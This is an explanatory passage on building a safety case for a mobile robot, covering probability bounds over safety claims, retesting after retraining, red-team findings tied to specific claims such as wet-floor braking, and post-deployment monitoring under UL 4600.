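If the argument shows that the robot can hit a stationary object only when at least one of these claims is false, then

P(collision) ≤ the sum of the probabilities that each claim is false

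Engineers can test the brakes thousands of times without the network, and those results remain valid after retraining. They should repeat the clearance tests if the retrained robot takes different routes. The sum is reliable only if the list of claims is complete. Claims about stationary objects don't cover a person who steps in front of the robot, so the safety case needs further claims about people.

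A red-team report is more useful when its results bear on specific claims in the safety argument. A finding that the brakes slowed the robot at only 0.8 m/s² on a wet floor contradicts a specific claim, even if the robot hit nothing, whereas "no collisions in 500 runs" is hard to relate to any particular claim. The developer can then improve the brakes, lower the speed limit or keep the robot off wet floors, and has to update the evidence for whichever claims the change affects. UL 4600 also calls for such measurements after deployment, so that a rise in clearance errors or emergency stops can reveal a false assumption before it causes a collision.
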